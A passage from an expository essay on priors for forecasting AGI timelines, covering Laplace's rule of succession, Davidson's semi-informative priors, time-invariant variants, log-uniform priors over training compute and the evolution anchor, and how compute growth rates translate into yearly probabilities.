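Climate scientists could narrow the gap between their priors by studying clouds, ice ages and the temperature record. Biologists have no comparable theory that breaks r into parts they can measure separately. Older traces of life on Earth would increase Kipping's odds, but they would still come from a planet where life had to begin for anyone to find them.

Life that arose independently somewhere else would be much stronger evidence, because humans could exist without it. Spiegel and Turner consider a hypothetical discovery that life began independently on Mars within half a billion years of the planet becoming habitable. If r is the same on both planets, this discovery would multiply the likelihood by 1 − e^(−0.5r), which approaches zero as r does. In the optimistic case, the probability that r is below 1 would fall from 9% to 1% under the logarithmic prior,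 and that prior would no longer need a lower limit. Under the prior uniform in the average wait, with its minimum rate of 0.001, the probability would fall from 99% to 45%.

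## Laplace's rule applied to AGI

Nobody has yet built AGI, so a forecaster who wants to judge its chances from past attempts has only failures to count. Laplace's rule of succession still gives a probability. It treats the attempts as a series of *trials*, each with the same unknown chance p of success, and puts a uniform prior on p.

### From a uniform prior to a forecast

The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Multiplying this by a uniform prior gives p a posterior density of (n + 1)(1 − p)^n, where the factor n + 1 makes the total equal 1. The next m trials all fail with probability (1 − p)^m, and averaging this over the posterior gives

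∫₀¹ (n + 1)(1 − p)^(n + m) dp = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

The chance that the next trial succeeds is therefore 1/(n + 2). A forecaster gets the same fraction by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and taking the proportion of successes.

Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* explains the rule with billiard balls, which also give the formula without calculus. Someone rolls a ball to mark a random position on a table, then rolls more balls and counts each one that stops to the left of the marker as a success. After n failures, the marker is the leftmost of n + 1 balls. Each ball is equally likely to be leftmost, so the probability of this is 1/(n + 1). The probability that the marker is the leftmost of all n + m + 1 balls after m more rolls is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second probability by the first gives (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), the probability of m more failures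 after n failures.

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson applied the rule to AGI. His definition of AGI also required it to cost no more than a human doing the same work. He treated each calendar year as a trial and started counting in 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College founded the field of AI. By 2020 there had been 64 failures, and 16 more trials remained until the end of 2036. The formula gives a probability of 65/81, or 0.80, that all 16 fail, and so a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

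### What the rule implies about 1956

Davidson thinks this forecast is too high, because the same rule gives absurd answers for the early years of the field. A uniform prior makes the average value of p 1/2, so someone who used it at the Dartmouth workshop would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance (1 − 1/11) of arriving within ten. The Jeffreys prior for a fixed number of coin tosses gives 82% for the same ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly. Davidson lists 11 that succeeded, and they took a median of 75 years.

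*Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* also criticizes the uniform prior for giving the same probability to values of p between 0 and 0.0001 as to values between 0.3456 and 0.3457, even though many processes rarely succeed.

Davidson also objects that the answer depends on the length of a trial. The 91% becomes 83% if a trial lasts two years and 99% if it lasts a month.

| Length of a trial | AGI within ten years of the start | No AGI in the first 64 years | AGI by 2036, after 64 years of failure |
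|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 83% | 3.0% | 19.5% |
| One year | 91% | 1.5% | 19.8% |
| One month | 99% | 0.1% | 20.0% |

The last column hardly changes. The forecaster Nuño Sempere made this point when Davidson summarized his *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021) on a forum. Sempere also noted that the Dartmouth organizers were very optimistic, since they proposed that ten people work for two months and expected a significant advance. Sempere was still tempted to use Laplace's rule.

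Davidson agreed that the unit eventually stops mattering, but only once so much time has passed that the rule would have led people to expect AGI already. The table's third column shows how surprising the failures are under the rule, and this still depends on the unit.

It matters as soon as a forecaster takes any alternative seriously. Suppose that in 1956 someone gives a probability of 20% to AGI being impossible and 80% to Laplace's rule with yearly trials. After 64 years without AGI, the probability that it is impossible has risen to 94%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is only 1.1%. With monthly trials, that chance is 0.1%. (Davidson, who used the yearly version as an argument against the rule, gives 92% and 1.6%, but the formula gives 94% and 1.1%.)

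### Removing the unit of time

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, tried to remove the dependence on the unit without using further knowledge. In their example, seismologists have watched a region for a decade without recording an earthquake. If they treat the decade as one trial, Laplace's rule gives a 2/3 chance that the next decade will also be quiet. If they treat it as ten yearly trials, the chance is 11/21, or 0.52. If they divide it into N equal trials, the chance is (N + 1)/(2N + 1), which approaches 1/2 as N grows.

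Sevilla and Erdil replace the trials with a Poisson process, in which events happen independently of each other at a constant average rate λ. They want the prior to be the same in years as in days, and this again leads to the log-uniform prior, 1/λ. If S events have happened in T years, the probability of none in the next t years is then

(1 + t/T)^(−S)

The formula fails for an event that has never happened. With S = 0, it gives a probability of 1 that the event will never happen. The posterior behind the formula also integrates to infinity, so it isn't a valid probability distribution.

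The Jeffreys rule runs into the same difficulty, as it did for the coin tossed until the first head. Building AGI is also an experiment that ends with the first success, and after n failures its Jeffreys prior gives a posterior proportional to

p^(−1) (1 − p)^(n − 1/2)

If the prior for p, the yearly chance of AGI, is proportional to 1/p, the posterior is also almost exactly proportional to 1/p for small p, however many years have passed without AGI. Its integral is therefore infinite. Excluding very small values of p makes the integral finite, but the forecast then depends on the cutoff. After 64 years without AGI, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 9% if the smallest yearly chance allowed is one in a thousand, 2.5% if it is one in a million and 1.4% if it is one in a billion.

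Sevilla and Erdil's solution is to add one imaginary success. For an event that has not happened in T years, the probability that it does not happen in the next t years becomes

(1 + t/T)^(−1) = T/(T + t)

The same formula follows from dividing time into ever smaller intervals in Laplace's rule, and also from a simplified form of Solomonoff induction, a method that gives simpler computer programs a higher prior probability. For AGI, the formula gives a 64/80 probability of no AGI by 2036, and so again a 20% chance of AGI by then.

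The imaginary success multiplies the prior 1/λ by λ, which makes it constant, so the time-invariant rule is a uniform prior on the yearly rate. Half an imaginary success would make the prior 1/√λ instead, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 11%. Each prior gives the same forecast whether time is measured in days or years, but the two differ greatly about the more distant future. The chance of AGI reaches 50% after another 64 years with one imaginary success, and after another 192 years with half of one.

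Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, had already proposed a formula of this kind, a *Pareto distribution*, in which someone who has waited T years will wait at least t more with probability (T/(T + t))^a, where a is a constant. Laplace's rule was one of their three justifications for it. The constant a plays the same role as the number of imaginary successes, so the forecast again depends on a number that the record of failures does not supply. Fallenstein and Mennen were forecasting when researchers would have a clear path to AGI, not when AGI would arrive.

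None of these formulas solves the problem Davidson raised about the early years. After one year of failure, the time-invariant rule gives a 91% chance of AGI in the next ten years, and the chance is even higher after a shorter period. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that the added success makes low rates artificially improbable, and they warn that the rule works poorly when there is good reason to expect a long wait. In such cases they think it better to build that reason into the prior, as Davidson does.

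### Adding a first-trial probability

Davidson replaces the uniform prior with a prior from the beta family, which includes both the uniform and the Jeffreys priors for a coin. He specifies it with the chance of success on the first trial (the *first-trial probability*) and the number of imaginary successes added to the record (*virtual successes*). The number of virtual successes determines how quickly failures lower the estimate. Laplace's rule has a first-trial probability of 1/2 and one virtual success.

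If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is

1 / (N + n/v)

With one virtual success, the probability that the next m trials all fail is

(N − 1 + n) / (N − 1 + n + m)

If the first trial has a 1/N chance of success, the rule gives an even chance, before any trials, of success within the first N − 1. Davidson's central choice for yearly trials is 1/300. The chance that AGI does not arrive by 2036 is then 363/379, which leaves a 4.2% chance that it does. The time-invariant rule would give the same answer if researchers had failed for 299 years before 1956 as well as the 64 years after it.

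Davidson used four kinds of past example to estimate the first-trial probability. Fields of science that set out to build an ambitious technology suggested anything from 1/3000 to 1/50. He argued that the figure should be below 1/100, because researchers are pursuing perhaps ten transformative technologies at once and he expects an average of fewer than 0.5 successes per decade. The rarity of developments that have transformed work and society suggested a figure below 1/130, and the rate at which mathematicians resolve notable conjectures suggested about 1/170. He considers these arguments fairly weak and says that reasonable people could differ from him by a factor of three or more. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, which gives a 1.5% to 9% chance of AGI by 2036.

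To choose the number of virtual successes, he considered how much someone ought to learn from failure. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, then after 50 failures the estimate falls to 1/600 with 0.1 virtual successes, but only to 1/105 with 10. He finds the first change much too large and the second much too small, and prefers a number between 0.5 and 1. Sevilla and Erdil would have liked a more rigorous argument for this choice, but the choice makes little difference here. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, going from 1 virtual success to 0.5 lowers the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%.

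The length of a trial no longer matters if the forecaster adjusts the first-trial probability to match. Suppose someone in 1956 gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in the first 20 years. With one virtual success, this requires a first-trial probability of 1/181 for yearly trials or 1/2161 for monthly ones. After 64 years of failure, the chance of AGI in the next 16 years, by 2036, is 16/260 with yearly trials and 192/3,120 with monthly ones. Both are 6.2%, because switching to months multiplies the numerator and denominator by 12. Laplace's rule lacks this property because its first-trial probability is 1/2 whether a trial is a year, a month or a day.

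The forecast is the same in any unit of time because the forecaster enters a length of time, which can be converted between units. That does not help someone who is unsure whether to measure progress in time at all.

### Years, researchers and compute

Davidson used three definitions of a trial: a calendar year, a 1% increase in the total researcher-years devoted to AI, and a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute yet used to develop an AI system.

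He first kept Laplace's first-trial probability of 1/2 and varied what counts as a trial. The chance of AGI by 2036 then ranged from 14% to 71%. When there are many small trials, Laplace's rule makes the chance of continued failure roughly equal to the number of trials so far divided by the number there will have been by 2036. If each calendar year is a trial, the number rises from 64 to 80, which gives a 20% chance of AGI. The 71% figure comes from treating each researcher-year as a trial, since their total more than triples by 2036.

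Davidson rejected individual researcher-years as trials because they give strange results when the workforce grows exponentially. The chance of AGI is concentrated in a few decades, and even a thousand years of failure would not lower the estimated chance of success in the next year. He preferred percentage increases, which suit someone who does not know even the order of magnitude of the effort required. Whether equal percentage increases should be assigned equal chances depends partly on how research works.

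With a low first-trial probability, the differences are smaller but still large.

| Trial definition | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% |

To move from years to researcher-years, Davidson needed a new first-trial probability. He chose one that would leave the forecast unchanged if AI were a typical field, with researcher-years growing at 4.3% a year, the average growth of American research from 1930 to 2014. He estimated from the number of published papers that AI research actually grew by about 11% a year. At that rate, each calendar year contains about 2.5 times as many trials as it would in a typical field, so the 64 years of failure count as about 159 and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40. The chance of AGI becomes 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%.

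Faster growth adds both failures to learn from and chances of success. The added chances have the larger effect here because the low first-trial probability limits how much anyone learns from failure. The result also depends on the growth rate treated as typical. At 8.6% a year, the central estimate is 5.1%.

For compute, Davidson assumed that the first trial used the amount one dollar would buy in 1956. By 2020, the price of computation had fallen by 11 orders of magnitude and OpenAI had spent about $4.6 million on computation for its language model GPT-3, so the largest amount used had grown by almost 18 orders of magnitude. He expected prices to fall by another two orders of magnitude by 2036 and considered spending of either $100 million or $100 billion on the largest system, which would add about 3.3 or 6.3 orders of magnitude.

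He also had to convert between research and compute. OpenAI had found that better algorithms reduced the computation needed for a given result in image recognition by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about 5.5 halvings. Total researcher-years had roughly doubled in that time, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to five doublings of compute. The chance of AGI by 2036 came to 7% with the lower spending and 13% with the higher.

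His central estimate of 15% for compute is higher because it averages these results with three models based on the computation in brains or during evolution. Two of the four models start counting failures only when developers could afford as much computation as a human brain performs in two weeks. GPT-3 used only about 300 times that amount, so there had been few failures to lower the estimate. Giving no weight to a late start reduces the central estimate to 12%, so some of the difference between 4% and 15% comes from the starting date, not from counting compute instead of years.

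### Averaging over the definitions

In his central forecast, Davidson gave each of the three trial definitions an initial weight of 30% and the remaining 10% to AGI being impossible. He calls this distribution over priors a *hyperprior* and updates its weights by Bayes' theorem. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the probability of no AGI by 2020 was 82% with yearly trials and 65% with researcher-year trials. If these were the only two definitions and started with equal weights, the absence of AGI by 2020 would change the weights to about 56% for yearly trials and 44% for researcher-year trials.

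The result is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. More sceptical inputs give 1% and 5%, and more aggressive inputs give 18% and 35%.

The hyperprior uses the record of failures consistently, but the weights stay close to where Davidson put them because none of the three definitions made failure very surprising. He weighted the definitions equally. Those based on researcher-years and compute use more information about what goes into AI research but also require more speculation, and he thought these two considerations balanced. Another forecaster could weigh them differently or add other definitions. Davidson considered using the falling price of compute, and he suggests future work on trials that combine labour and compute.

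### Is an invention like a series of coin tosses?

Epoch AI's review *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) finds that Davidson's conclusions depend very heavily on the choice of past examples. It also calls the assumption of a constant chance of success somewhat dubious.

Some readers of the review objected more strongly to that assumption. Inventors in ancient Greece had almost no chance of making an electric light bulb. By the early nineteenth century people could make expensive bulbs that soon burned out, and decades of progress in materials and theory then made a practical one nearly inevitable. On this view, the chance of success starts near zero and then rises steeply, so early failures are weak evidence about later attempts. A comment on *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* makes the same objection about AI, because the technology improves between attempts.

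Another reader defended the assumption that every trial has the same chance of success by pointing out that Thomas Edison tested thousands of plant materials for his filament, and any of them might have worked. But Edison's tests took up only a small part of the history of the light bulb, while Davidson's trials are supposed to cover the whole history of AI.

Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic, but argues that it hardly affects his forecast. Someone can read his formulas as a probability distribution over the total time, research or compute that AGI will take, and find that distribution reasonable without believing that a coin is tossed every year. He argues that the choice of inputs matters much more than the type of distribution.

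Davidson also tested models in which AGI requires several separate achievements, each with its own unknown difficulty. In these models, the yearly chance of AGI starts very low, rises and later declines, much as the critics say it should. He adjusted the inputs to keep the probability of AGI in the first 100 years at about 25%. The forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with 100. When the achievements had to come one after another, the yearly chance after 50 years was within a factor of about two of the simple model's. He considers these results inconclusive because he tried only a few such models.

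These models give similar forecasts because they include no information about how many achievements remain. That information would change the forecasts a lot. In one of Davidson's examples, each remaining achievement follows Laplace's rule with yearly trials from 1956. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 20% if one achievement remains, 4% if two remain and 0.8% if three remain. His defence therefore works for someone who knows only that AGI does not exist yet, but most people who object to the constant chance think they know more.

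### What counting failures leaves out

Davidson deliberately left out evidence about what AI systems could do, how they worked and how quickly they were improving. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received a yearly report stating only how many AI researchers there were, how much compute they used and whether AGI existed. He meant the result as a starting point, to be revised in light of the evidence he left out. He compares relying on that starting point alone, when better evidence is available, to estimating the next iPhone's release date from past releases after Apple has announced the date.

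This method counts every year that ends without AGI as a failure, even if progress was rapid, and each failure lowers the estimated chance of success on the next trial. Davidson acknowledges that growth in the number of researchers may be a sign that earlier research went well, and that none of his trial definitions accounts for this.

Leaving out this evidence can make a forecast too high or too low. Davidson thought his near-term probabilities were too high because the systems of 2021 were far less capable than AGI. His central forecast for 2036 falls from 8.0% to 4.6% if that gap makes one confident that AGI will not arrive by 2025. Evidence that systems are close to AGI would raise the forecast, but a count of failed trials cannot represent it.

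A forecaster using the rule also can't easily include a belief that some amount of effort would almost certainly be enough. With one virtual success, the probability of continued failure declines slowly, so a forecaster who wants only a 10% chance of failure after 100 trials has to put half of the probability on the first 11 trials. Davidson recommends a log-uniform distribution for people who think they can name a minimum and maximum amount of compute for AGI.

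## How much compute AGI needs

A log-uniform prior over the training compute for AGI needs a lower and an upper limit. Suppose that 10^23 operations are too few and 10^43 are enough. The lower figure is about a third of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The upper figure is a rough guess at the computation in animal brains during the evolution of human intelligence. It is an upper limit because a developer who could repeat evolution on a computer would probably produce something as intelligent as a human. How probable is it that 10^33 operations are enough?

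### Three answers

If the prior is uniform over the number of operations, the probability is (10^33 − 10^23) / (10^43 − 10^23), or about one in ten billion. If it is uniform over the logarithm, only the exponents matter, and the probability is (33 − 23) / (43 − 23), or 50%. It is also possible to take the logarithm twice, which makes the prior log-uniform over the exponent. The probability is then

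ln(33/23) / ln(43/23) = 0.58

| Uniform prior on | Probability that 10^33 operations are enough | Amount with an even chance of being enough |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 0.00000001% | 5 × 10^42 |
| Logarithm of operations | 50% | 10^33 |
| Logarithm of the logarithm | 58% | 3 × 10^31 |

A forecaster could also put a uniform prior on the reciprocal of the requirement, which is the number of AGIs a developer could train per operation. The chance that 10^33 operations are not enough is then one in ten billion.

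The two logarithmic answers are close because the larger exponent, 43, is less than twice the smaller one. Unlike the single logarithm, however, the double logarithm has the defect that its answer depends on the unit. AI researchers sometimes measure compute in petaflop/s-days, each of which is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. Switching to this unit subtracts 19.9 from every exponent and raises the double logarithm's probability from 58% to 72%. The extra centimetre of box width caused the same problem for the cubes.

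### An argument about algorithms

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the AI theorist Yudkowsky argued that the amount of computation in brains or in evolution doesn't help predict when AGI will arrive. He dismissed the figure of 10^43 in particular, because human inventors use computation so differently from evolution. In a later online discussion, two commenters disagreed about whether this figure is evidence about methods that need less computation. One defended the log-uniform answer of 50% as a reasonable first guess. The other, a critic of the estimate, was surprised that anyone would accept it.

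The critic granted that programmers can often make an algorithm ten times faster. But making it ten billion times faster usually requires a different kind of algorithm, and the critic thought that the amount of compute the old one needed is then no evidence of how much the new one will need. On this view, learning that brute-force evolution takes 10^43 operations rather than 10^70 should not make anyone more confident that a cleverer method could work with 10^30.

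The defender replied that savings as large as going from 10^40 to 10^30 operations are routine in computer science when the inputs are large enough, and that the slower and faster algorithms are often very similar. For example, with an input of 10^10 items, an algorithm that takes n⁴ steps needs 10^40 operations, while one that takes n³ steps needs 10^30. The defender mostly had traditional problems in mind, such as network problems, and admitted to having much less data about machine learning.

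The critic also asked whether the rule was supposed to hold generally. If a known method needs Y times more computation than some starting amount, is there always a 50% chance that √Y times more would be enough? The critic said trivial counterexamples were easy to find.

To sort 10^10 items, a naive method makes up to about 10^20 comparisons, and any method must make at least about 10^10 to take account of every item. The log-uniform guess for the smallest sufficient number has a median of 10^15. The true minimum for methods that compare items is about 3 × 10^11, far below the median but well inside the range. One case can't refute a rule that gives only probabilities, so it would take many to find out whether the true minimums are spread evenly over the orders of magnitude or tend to lie near one end.

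The defender said that the rule is only for someone who knows the two limits and nothing else, and that further evidence would often improve the guess. The rule was meant to apply to unknown numbers in general, including the mass of a random object in the universe. That example is less helpful than it looks, because dust grains far outnumber planets, so an object picked with equal chances from all of them would almost certainly be tiny. As with Bertrand's chord, the answer depends on how someone picks the object.

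The defender did not think the single logarithm was right for every range. If a task were possible with 2^(2^100) operations but not with 2^(2^10), the defender would guess a median nearer 2^(2^50) than 2^(2^99). A log-uniform prior gives 2^(2^99), while a prior uniform in the double logarithm gives 2^(2^55), which is close to 2^(2^50). The unit hardly matters here, because measuring in petaflop/s-days subtracts only 66 from an exponent that is already 1,024 at the lower limit. The concession is therefore sensible for such enormous ranges, but it makes the choice of variable depend on the width of the range, and the rule of thumb doesn't specify how wide the range must be before switching to the double logarithm.

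The critic and the defender disagreed partly because they were estimating different probabilities. The defender took the rule to give a 20% chance of AGI by any method if developers gained four orders of magnitude of compute today. The critic took the 20% to apply to a method derived from brute-force evolution, and thought it far too high because evolution is much too inefficient to work at that scale. If one method works with 10^43 operations, the most efficient method needs at most that many, whatever kind of algorithm it is. The critic is right, though, that this limit doesn't determine how to distribute probability below it.

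### Moving the upper limit

To test whether the upper limit mattered, the critic asked what would change if brute-force evolution took 10^60 operations instead of 10^43. The defender answered that each order of magnitude between the present and the upper limit gets a probability of about 5% if there are 20 of them and about 2.5% if there are 40, and considered this factor of two a large change.

The table keeps the lower limit at 10^23 and varies the upper one.

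| Upper limit | Each order of magnitude, log-uniform | 10^33 enough, uniform over operations | 10^33 enough, log-uniform | 10^33 enough, double logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^40 | 5.8% | 1 in 20 million | 58% | 64% |
| 10^43 | 5.0% | 1 in 10^10 | 50% | 58% |
| 10^53 | 3.3% | 1 in 10^20 | 33% | 43% |
| 10^63 | 2.5% | 1 in 10^30 | 25% | 36% |

The upper limit affects the log-uniform answer this much because the forecaster uses so little other information. Suppose someone who has studied machine learning puts a bell curve on the exponent, centred on 32 with a standard deviation of 5, and excludes anything below 10^23 or above 10^43 operations. The probability that 10^33 operations are enough is then 57%. Raising the upper limit to 10^60 lowers it only to 56%, while the log-uniform answer falls from 50% to 27%. The critic's complaint that the upper limit makes no difference is therefore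 fair for people who already have a well-supported view of the middle of the range, but not for someone who has only the two limits.

The limit is uncertain. The report that made it influential calculates it as 10^41, not 10^43, in a passage quoted in Sempere's *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*. The calculation assumes that about 10^21 animals were alive at any one time and that the average one had a nervous system like a tiny worm's, performing 10^4 operations a second. Together they performed 10^25 operations a second, and multiplying by the roughly 10^16 seconds since the first neurons gives 10^41.

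Sempere objects that this counts only the neurons. What a neuron does depends on what the animal senses, so a simulation of evolution would also have to simulate the animals' surroundings, just as a program that learns to play Go has to keep track of the board. He does not know how much compute this would add. A world like the one in the video game Minecraft would add almost nothing to the total, but a detailed copy of the Earth might raise it by many orders of magnitude.

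One of his examples of a simulation that needs a lot of compute is weather forecasting, on a supercomputer that performs 6 × 10^16 operations a second. That is less than a hundred-millionth of the 10^25 already assigned to neurons, so adding surroundings simulated at the resolution of a weather forecast would leave the limit about the same. His objection has a large effect only if intelligence needs a much more detailed world to evolve in, and nobody has shown whether it does. If the extra detail multiplied the compute needed for the simulation by 10^12, the limit would rise from 10^41 to 10^53, and the log-uniform answer would fall from 56% to 33%.

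In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate how much computation it would take to simulate the surroundings. They made little progress, so they looked for a limit based on energy instead. They took the total energy that the Earth has received from the Sun and asked how much computation it could have powered. An earlier estimate of this kind had used the theoretical minimum energy for a computation. Ahuja and Schmidt used the efficiency of the human brain, which gives 6 × 10^40 operations, and of the whole human body, which gives 2 × 10^40. These figures are four to six orders of magnitude below the earlier estimate.

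They consider even these limits conservative, because most sunlight never powers anything as efficient at computing as a brain. But a computer might need far more operations to simulate a river than a brain could perform with the river's energy, so their draft does not fully answer Sempere. The agreement with 10^41 is still mildly reassuring, because the two methods start from different facts.

### What failed training runs imply

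The lower limit can move too. Suppose that 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly the scale of the largest training runs of 2025, were not enough. The base-10 logarithm of this number is 26.7, which leaves 16.3 orders of magnitude below 10^43. Under the log-uniform prior, each order of magnitude now has a probability of 1/16.3, or 6.1%. The chance that 10^33 operations are enough falls from 50% to 39%, because amounts up to 5 × 10^26 have been ruled out.

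Developers rarely publish how much compute their newest models use, but an error in this figure changes the probabilities only slightly. Each remaining order of magnitude gets a probability of 6.5% if a run of 5 × 10^27 operations has also failed to produce AGI, and 7.0% if a run of 5 × 10^28 has.

Each failure raises the chance that the next tenfold increase in compute will succeed, because the same total probability is divided among fewer remaining possibilities. That chance is 5% at 10^23, 10% at 10^33 and 100% at 10^42, since the prior gives no probability to anything above 10^43. When Davidson's rule is applied to trials of compute, each failure instead lowers the chance that the next trial will succeed. Two forecasters who both treat equal percentage increases in compute alike can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same failed training run.

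The critic expected failures with neural networks to be discouraging. If a network with 10^11 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) is not AGI, one with 10^16 might be. But if one with 10^26 is still not AGI, the critic thought that progress had probably levelled off and that 10^31 parameters were less likely to help. The defender doubted this comparison and said that an unknown number is in any case much more likely to lie between 10^11 and 10^16 than between 10^26 and 10^31. A log-uniform prior covering both ranges gives them the same probability, while a prior uniform in the double logarithm makes the lower range about twice as probable. The defender was perhaps thinking of numbers with no known upper limit, for which the probability must eventually decline, but the remark departs from the rule the defender had proposed.

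If the upper limit is uncertain, the probability for each remaining order of magnitude rises more slowly after failures. One participant in the discussion thought that at least 90% of the probability should be below 10^43, which leaves up to 10% for the possibility that even this much compute would not be enough without big new ideas. If 10% is above the limit and the rest is log-uniform from 10^23 to 10^43, each order of magnitude starts at 4.5%. After failure at 5 × 10^26, each remaining order of magnitude below the limit has 5.4%, and the probability that 10^43 is not enough has risen to 12%. If developers reached 10^42 without success, the last order of magnitude would have a 31% chance.

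It is also unclear what a failed training run excludes, because it shows only that a certain amount of compute was not enough with the methods and data used. If a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, as in the calculation Sempere quotes, it performs about 10^24 in 30 years. On that estimate, people learn to do what AGI is supposed to do with less computation than the largest training runs, although they start with brains that evolution has already shaped. So 5 × 10^26 is not a firm lower limit on what the best possible method would need. If failure removed only half the probability between 10^23 and 5 × 10^26, each higher order of magnitude would get 5.5% instead of 6.1%.

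A forecaster who states the requirement in effective compute has to make a different correction. After a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, a failed run of 5 × 10^26 counts as 5 × 10^27, and each remaining order of magnitude up to 10^43 gets 6.5% of the probability.

### Why nobody is uniform over operations

Neither commenter considered spreading probability evenly over the number of operations. With limits of 10^23 and 10^43, that prior gives a 90% chance that the requirement is above 10^42. Increasing compute from 10^23 to 10^33 would add almost nothing to a developer's chance of success. At the efficiency one participant assumed, a computer running on about half the Sun's power output would need more than three months to perform 10^43 operations. Under this prior, AGI is therefore practically impossible without engineering on the scale of the solar system.

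This forecast is far too confident for someone who claims to know nothing, but that alone does not show that the variable is wrong. Suppose a computer picks a whole number between 10^23 and 10^43, with every number equally likely. Someone who knows this should give a probability of one in ten billion that the number is below 10^33, even though the range is the same as before. So a wide range does not by itself rule out a uniform prior.

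Symmetry doesn't rule out a uniform prior either. The prior stays uniform when the unit changes. The requirement used for the cubes is stronger, that intervals spanning equal ratios have equal probability, and a person who knows only the limits need not accept it.

Both commenters rejected the uniform prior over operations because of experience with computation. Davidson's figures show how quickly both the compute used for AI and the efficiency of algorithms have multiplied. Programmers who replace a brute-force method often reduce the number of operations by a factor of ten, and sometimes by vastly more. Both commenters expected people to find a method that needs much less compute than repeating evolution. That is hard to reconcile with the uniform prior, which gives a 90% chance that the most efficient method needs at least a tenth as much. They still disagreed about how often the savings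 reach a factor of ten billion.

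## From compute to dates

To turn a prior over the training compute needed for AGI into a prior over dates, a forecaster also has to predict how much compute the largest training run will use in each future year. If compute is the only obstacle, AGI arrives when that amount first exceeds the requirement.

### Growth and the yearly probability

Let L(t) be the base-10 logarithm of the compute in the largest training run at time t, and suppose a prior spreads probability evenly over W orders of magnitude. The change-of-variable rule gives the density over dates:

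p(t) = (1/W) × dL/dt

The chance that AGI arrives in a given year is therefore the number of orders of magnitude of compute that developers add that year, divided by W. A prior that is uniform over log compute is also uniform over years if compute grows at a constant exponential rate, because developers then add the same number of orders of magnitude every year, but not if the growth rate changes.

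If W is 20, each year gets a probability of 3.5% while compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or about fivefold. If growth slows to 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, or about 41%, each year gets 0.75%. The yearly probability falls by a factor of nearly five, although the forecaster has learned nothing new about what AGI requires.

These are the probabilities at the start. After ten years of fast growth without AGI, 13 of the 20 orders of magnitude remain. The chance of AGI in the following year is then 0.7/13, or 5.4%, if fast growth continues, and 0.15/13, or 1.2%, if it slows. Ten years without AGI raise both probabilities but don't change their ratio.

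Suppose someone spreads their probability of AGI arriving evenly over the years from 2025 to 2100, and expects compute to grow fast for ten years and slowly after that. They then give 13% to the first 7 orders of magnitude of compute growth and 87% to the next 9.75, or 1.9% per order of magnitude in the fast period and 8.9% in the slow one. That is an odd opinion unless AGI depends more on years of thought than on compute.

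A slowdown of this size is plausible. Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, estimates that spending on compute grows about 2.5x a year and that hardware becomes 35–60% more cost-effective each year. He thinks spending can keep growing like this until around 2030, when each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for the next generation of models. If spending then stopped growing, better hardware would increase compute by only 0.13 to 0.20 orders of magnitude a year.

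### The argument for this decade

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner uses this slowdown to argue for early AGI. He used to think it unreasonable to concentrate probability on this decade, but changed his mind when he decided that uncertainty about AGI should be spread over orders of magnitude of effective compute rather than years.

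At its fastest, Moore's law (the steady improvement of computer chips) added 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude a decade. Aschenbrenner expects more than 10 this decade, including about 5 in four years. If probability is spread evenly over a range of 20 orders of magnitude, a decade of growth covers 5–7.5% of it at the Moore's law rate and at least half at the rate Aschenbrenner expects.

He expects much slower growth after the early 2030s, for three reasons. Spending on a training cluster can rise from a million dollars to perhaps a trillion only once, and then only as fast as the economy grows. At 2% a year, another tenfold increase would take 116 years. Chip designers will have used up most of the large gains from specializing chips for AI. Algorithms will keep improving, but more slowly, because most of the people who could work on them will already be doing so. He considers this last prediction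 the least certain.

Aschenbrenner concludes that the single most likely year for AGI should fall late this decade or soon after, even for people who disagree about the median. This is a weaker claim than his headline forecast of AGI by 2027. If the range were 40 orders of magnitude wide instead of 20, the most likely years would still fall in this decade, but the decade would have only a quarter of the probability.

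He also mentions a related chart by Matthew Barnett, a researcher then at Epoch AI. Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu had proposed estimating the compute requirement from the point at which judges could no longer reliably distinguish a model's scientific writing from an expert's. Epoch AI built an interactive forecast on this idea in 2023. It limits spending on a training run to a share of world output, so spending grows more slowly as it approaches the limit. In the forecast, the probability of *transformative AI*, AI with effects comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution, is 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. This averages about 8 percentage points a year before 2030, 1.4 from 2030 to 2050 and 0.1 after that. Some of this concentration comes from the compute requirement, which is not log-uniform in the model. Epoch AI did not offer the result as its considered view.

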